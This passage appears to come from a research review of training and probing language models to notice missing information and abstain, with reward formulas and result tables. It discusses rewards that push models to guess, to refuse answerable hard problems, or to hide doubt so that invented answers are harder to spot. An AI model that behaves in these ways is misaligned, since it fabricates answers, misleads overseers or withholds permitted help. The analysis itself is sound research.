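The main problem was that a threshold suited to one dataset didn't suit another. In the two models that the researchers examined more closely, the system blocked 94% to 99% of the mathematics questions and none of the SQuAD ones, even though the probe ranked questions better than chance within nearly every dataset. With Qwen3.5-9B, the system abstained on 86% of the unanswerable questions and 64% of the answerable ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 helped, but not enough to match the prompt.

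In conversations, the system asked a question instead of abstaining. A simulated user held the missing facts and supplied the one the model asked for. Because probes trained on single questions didn't transfer to conversations, the researchers trained new ones on other conversations. The table shows the share of conversations that ended with the task done correctly.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
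|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 76% | 60% | 51% | 81% |
| Restate all the user's messages before the final answer | 84% | 83% | 63% | 86% |
| Ask when the probe detects a gap | 69% | 68% | 58% | 85% |
| Ask whenever a needed fact is really missing | 72% | 68% | 66% | 86% |
| Ask at random, equally often | 51% | 54% | 30% | 58% |

When the probe triggered a question, a needed fact was missing 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 58% for questions asked at random times. But using the probe significantly improved on the unmodified model in only two of the four cases, and it made Qwen worse. Restating the user's messages, which requires no probe, did at least as well as the probe in every model.

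Perfect detection would have helped little, as the fourth row shows. Missing a gap often did no harm, because the model revised its premature answer when the next fact arrived. The best rule for when to ask was to keep asking until the user had nothing left to reveal, which succeeded in 72% to 92% of conversations. This rule isn't usable in practice, because it requires knowing in advance how many facts the user holds, but its success suggests that these models gained more from asking persistently than from timing their questions well.

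## Training models to stop when information is missing

A model that writes "we need the length of each sprint" and then invents a length may have detected the missing information only weakly, or nothing in its training or prompt may have encouraged it to stop. Further training helps distinguish these explanations because it can reward stopping. If a little training, or just a line in the prompt, makes the model abstain on underdetermined problems while still answering the others, it probably already had much of the ability to tell them apart.

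### Why guessing pays

Reasoning models are trained largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The usual score is 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. Arora, Liu and colleagues point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) that this scoring rewards guessing, an argument they credit to Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

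Suppose a model writes eight replies to a hard problem. Seven say "I don't know" and score 0, and one guesses correctly and scores 1, so the average score is 1/8. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.33 here. The guess gets 2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38, so the next update makes guessing more likely. A wrong guess in place of one of the abstentions would have got the same −0.38.

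Penalizing wrong answers can make guessing worse than abstaining, as it does on exams that deduct marks for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t points and an abstention earns 0, guessing has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above t/(1 + t). That threshold is 50% when t = 1 and 75% when t = 3.

An underdetermined problem has no single right answer. If the training set contains no such problems, abstaining never scores anything, so researchers add some and give a point for abstaining on them. If a model assigns probability u to a problem being underdetermined, and would solve it with probability s if it were not, abstaining scores u on average and attempting an answer scores (1 − u)s. On an easy problem, with s = 0.9, abstaining scores higher only if u is above 0.47. On a hard one, with s = 0.1, it scores higher once u is above 0.09,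 so this reward encourages models to refuse hard problems that have answers. Deducting a point for abstaining on a problem that has an answer raises the thresholds to 0.66 for the easy problem and 0.52 for the hard one.

### Training on solvable problems only

Shi and colleagues trained four models on competition mathematics, using the reward without that deduction. Every prompt allowed the reply "I don't know". Training on solvable problems alone made the models refuse unanswerable ones less often, with refusals falling by more than 80% in some cases. The researchers then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and trained the same starting models again. Each cell below gives the result of training on solvable problems only, then the result of training on the mixture.

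| Model | UMWP, refused | SelfAware, refused | GSM8K, solved | AMC 2023, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The mixture worked well for the three larger models. It prevented the loss of refusals, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could restore them in a model that had already stopped refusing.

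Accuracy only partly measures the downside of this training, because refusing a problem the model would have got wrong anyway doesn't lower accuracy. The refusals on SelfAware are also hard to interpret. The test used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and all the answerable questions came from mathematics, so a model that had learned to refuse nearly every factual question would score just as well.

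### Separating noticing from stopping

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used separate judging prompts to check whether a model's response showed any recognition that information was missing and whether the model abstained. The judge agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time on each task.

The researchers compared two kinds of training. Plain reinforcement learning gave the model a point for abstaining on an incomplete question and deducted a point for abstaining on a solvable one. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, also makes the model write a short judgment before it starts solving. In the judgment, the model lists what information the question gives and what is needed to answer it, considers whether the given information is enough, and ends with "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable",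 it must stop reasoning and abstain. In one example, Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, and the model notes in its judgment that the total number of slices is missing.

| Model | Training | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Solvable questions refused | Solvable questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None added | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0% | 91.8% |
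| | Plain | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | None added | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0% | 97.5% |
| | Plain | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% | 93.4% |

Before the added training, both models abstained on only about 40% of the questions where they had detected missing information. If Judge-Then-Solve had changed only what the DeepSeek model did after detection, its overall abstention rate would have risen to about 45%. That rise accounts for 27 of the 70 percentage points it gained, and the other 43 came with more frequent detection. For Qwen, the corresponding figures are 31 and 20 points.

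Both noticing and abstaining changed with Judge-Then-Solve, but "noticing" here means writing that information is missing, and the format requires the model to write about whether the facts suffice. The model may have internally represented the gap even before training. The format also forbids solving after "unanswerable", which partly explains why the model almost always abstains after noticing a gap.

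The gains extended to questions on history, graduate-level science and medicine, although the training problems were mainly mathematical. Gu and colleagues also report that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete questions. The 18.6% matches the result for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the table. That model is far from the frontier, so the range is a poor guide to the best systems.

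### How much a prompt achieves

Three of the training studies also tried a prompt on the untrained model. Gu and colleagues told models to check first that they had all the necessary information. Qiu and colleagues warned that information might be missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable. The table shows how often each model flagged or refused the problems it should have.

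| Model | Study | Untrained | With the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Gu and colleagues | 18.6% | 52.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Gu and colleagues | 21.1% | 65.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 4.6% | 45.7% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qiu and colleagues | 28.0% | 81.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qiu and colleagues | 52.6% | 88.9% | 96.5% |
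| Qwen2.5-3B | Liang and colleagues | 9.4% | 59.2% | 68.1% |

The prompts produced about half to nine-tenths of the improvement that training did. A prompt can't teach a model much mathematics, so the untrained models must have been able to find many of these gaps. This is the best evidence in these studies that models fail largely because of their default behavior. It doesn't show that they had found the gaps before being prompted, because the instruction to check may be what made them look.

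Both the prompt and the examples caused few extra refusals of answerable questions, so a general tendency to refuse doesn't explain the effect. With the prompt, Gu and colleagues' models refused at most 1.2% of solvable questions. Liang and colleagues' examples raised refusals of answerable questions from 18.8% to 23.2%, compared with a 50-point rise on unanswerable ones.

### Asking for the missing fact

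Qiu and colleagues trained their models in conversations of up to four turns. If a model requested information about an incomplete problem, the system supplied the deleted sentence and the model could go on to solve the problem. If it answered too soon, it received negative feedback and could try again. Each premature answer halved the reward for detecting the gap, and requesting information about a complete problem was penalized.

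After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B eventually solved 61.6% of incomplete school problems, up from 1.8%. Some of the detections may have followed the negative feedback, which is itself a hint. False alarms remained rare. Based on the paper's precision and recall figures, the share of complete problems wrongly flagged rose from 2% to about 3.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and fell from 2.5% to 1.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

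Both models also improved on GSM8K problems with nothing missing (from 52% to 70%, and from 77% to 84%). Qiu and colleagues suggest that checking for gaps makes a model reason more carefully. Practice is a simpler explanation, since half the training problems were complete and the models were rewarded for answering them correctly. The models also got better at detecting missing information in general reading and common-sense questions. But the researchers had removed facts from those questions in the same way, so any cue left by the deletions could have helped there too.

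Liang and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples that a larger model had written, then rewarded it for identifying what was wrong with a question. The model earned 0.3 points for refusing an unanswerable question, or 1 point if its explanation matched a reference. It lost a point for refusing an answerable question. The table also shows the results of leaving out one component at a time.

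| Version of the 3B model | Unanswerable, refused | Refused with the right reason | Answerable, refused | Answerable, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Full training | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No worked examples first | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| No reward for the reason | 64.5% | 50.2% | 17.2% | 55.9% |
| No penalty for refusing answerable questions | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
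| No unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

The untrained model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its refusals did not indicate that information was missing. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples taught it to refuse, but it rarely gave the right reason.

Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2% after training, and Liang and colleagues conclude from this that training preserved performance on them. But a model trained without unanswerable questions solved 67.5% and refused almost none (last row), so learning to abstain reduced the accuracy gain by about ten points.

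The gains were smaller on two datasets that the model hadn't trained on. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 82% to 91% on SelfAware and from 30% to 40% on the other. Like the training data, these datasets include questions that nobody can answer, so the results don't separately measure how the model handles questions with missing facts.

### Stopping sooner, and a comparison with people

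*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* adds a penalty for reasoning on after noticing a gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 10 scores 0.625 if it abstains after sentence 40 and about 0.92 if it abstains after sentence 12.

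If no sentence mentions missing information, the penalty is zero. A 40-sentence trace that ends in an invented answer therefore gets a reward of 0.5 if it never mentions the gap, but only 0.125 if it mentions the gap in sentence 10. Abstaining correctly always gets a higher reward than either, but rewarding invented answers more when they leave out the doubt could make a model's failures harder to spot.

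Training raised abstention on unanswerable questions by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points across four small models and made traces 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about three points on average, but on school problems three of the models lost about 20 points between an intermediate stage of training and the end. In a separate test, the trained Qwen3-4B refused 18% of answerable questions, compared with 33% when a probe interrupted the untrained model. The gain in abstention was modest partly because the untrained models had already been told in the prompt that information might be missing.

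The researchers chose this reward after an experiment with people. They recruited 126 participants online and analysed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw examples of both kinds of question, then marked six questions as "answerable" or "not definitively answerable" and typed an answer or an explanation. Participants identified unanswerable questions better than chance, though less accurately than answerable ones, and spent about the same time on both.

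The reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants, and their traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. They usually mentioned missing information within the first quarter of the trace. The paper attributes this weakness to reasoning training, and versions of the same models without that training didn't have it.

The comparison somewhat favours the human participants, because they chose between two buttons while the models wrote free text. People and models also filled in missing information differently. People might name their own country's prime minister when a question didn't specify the country, whereas models tended to estimate a missing number, such as the typical number of students on a campus.

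### Contradictions and problems that are merely hard

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* trains models on contradictory problems and puzzles with no solution. A model earns one point for a right answer or for correctly replying "unsolvable", and loses half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. Qwen3-4B's detection rate for unsolvable problems rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on solvable problems rose from 43.4% to 69.4%.

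Most of the gain came from puzzles of the same types as in training. On competition mathematics, detection rose only from 14.8% to 40.4%. Proving that a maze has no exit also requires a search, so success on these puzzles is weak evidence that a model can notice a missing fact before solving.

Arora and colleagues used only solvable mathematics problems and rewarded models for abstaining when they would otherwise fail. A right answer earned 1, an abstention c, and a wrong answer 0. With these rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning could teach a model to abstain on almost every problem. If a model solves 20% of problems and c is 0.4, it earns twice as much by always abstaining as by always attempting an answer. Once it almost always abstains, it rarely produces a correct answer to learn from.

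Their remedy is to maximise

(1 − c) log(chance of success) + c log(1 − chance of error)

If the chance of success rises from 1% to 2% and abstention falls by one percentage point, the ordinary expected reward with c = 0.4 grows by only 0.006, whereas this objective grows by 0.42. Training therefore still strongly favors attempting an answer. On one set of competition problems, the most cautious setting cut a 4-billion-parameter model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

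The researchers also tested this model on *AbstentionBench*. Its average F1 for abstention rose from 0.472 at a low caution setting to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary model of the same size. The rise may reflect transfer from hard problems to unanswerable ones, but much of it could come from abstaining more often, with little improvement in telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. About 45% of the test questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on every question would score about 0.62 on the pooled set.

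### Looking inside before and after training

All these results come from replies and written traces, so they can't show whether training made the models better at detecting missing information or only more likely to say it was missing. Gu and colleagues also examined the models' next-token probabilities, which were more spread out on incomplete questions after Judge-Then-Solve training (average entropy rose from 0.36 to 0.63). But the trained and untrained models were writing different texts, so this doesn't show what either model had detected beforehand.

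A direct test would apply probes at the end of the prompt, before and after training, to the same matched pairs. Suppose training raises abstention from 20% to 80%. If the probe's AUROC is 0.9 both times, the model already had the information and training changed how the model used it. If the AUROC rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the information became easier to read. The test would need a new probe for each version of the model, because training may change the direction that encodes the information. It would also need a control model trained on the same problems with no reward for abstaining, since practice with mathematics alone could make the information easier to read.
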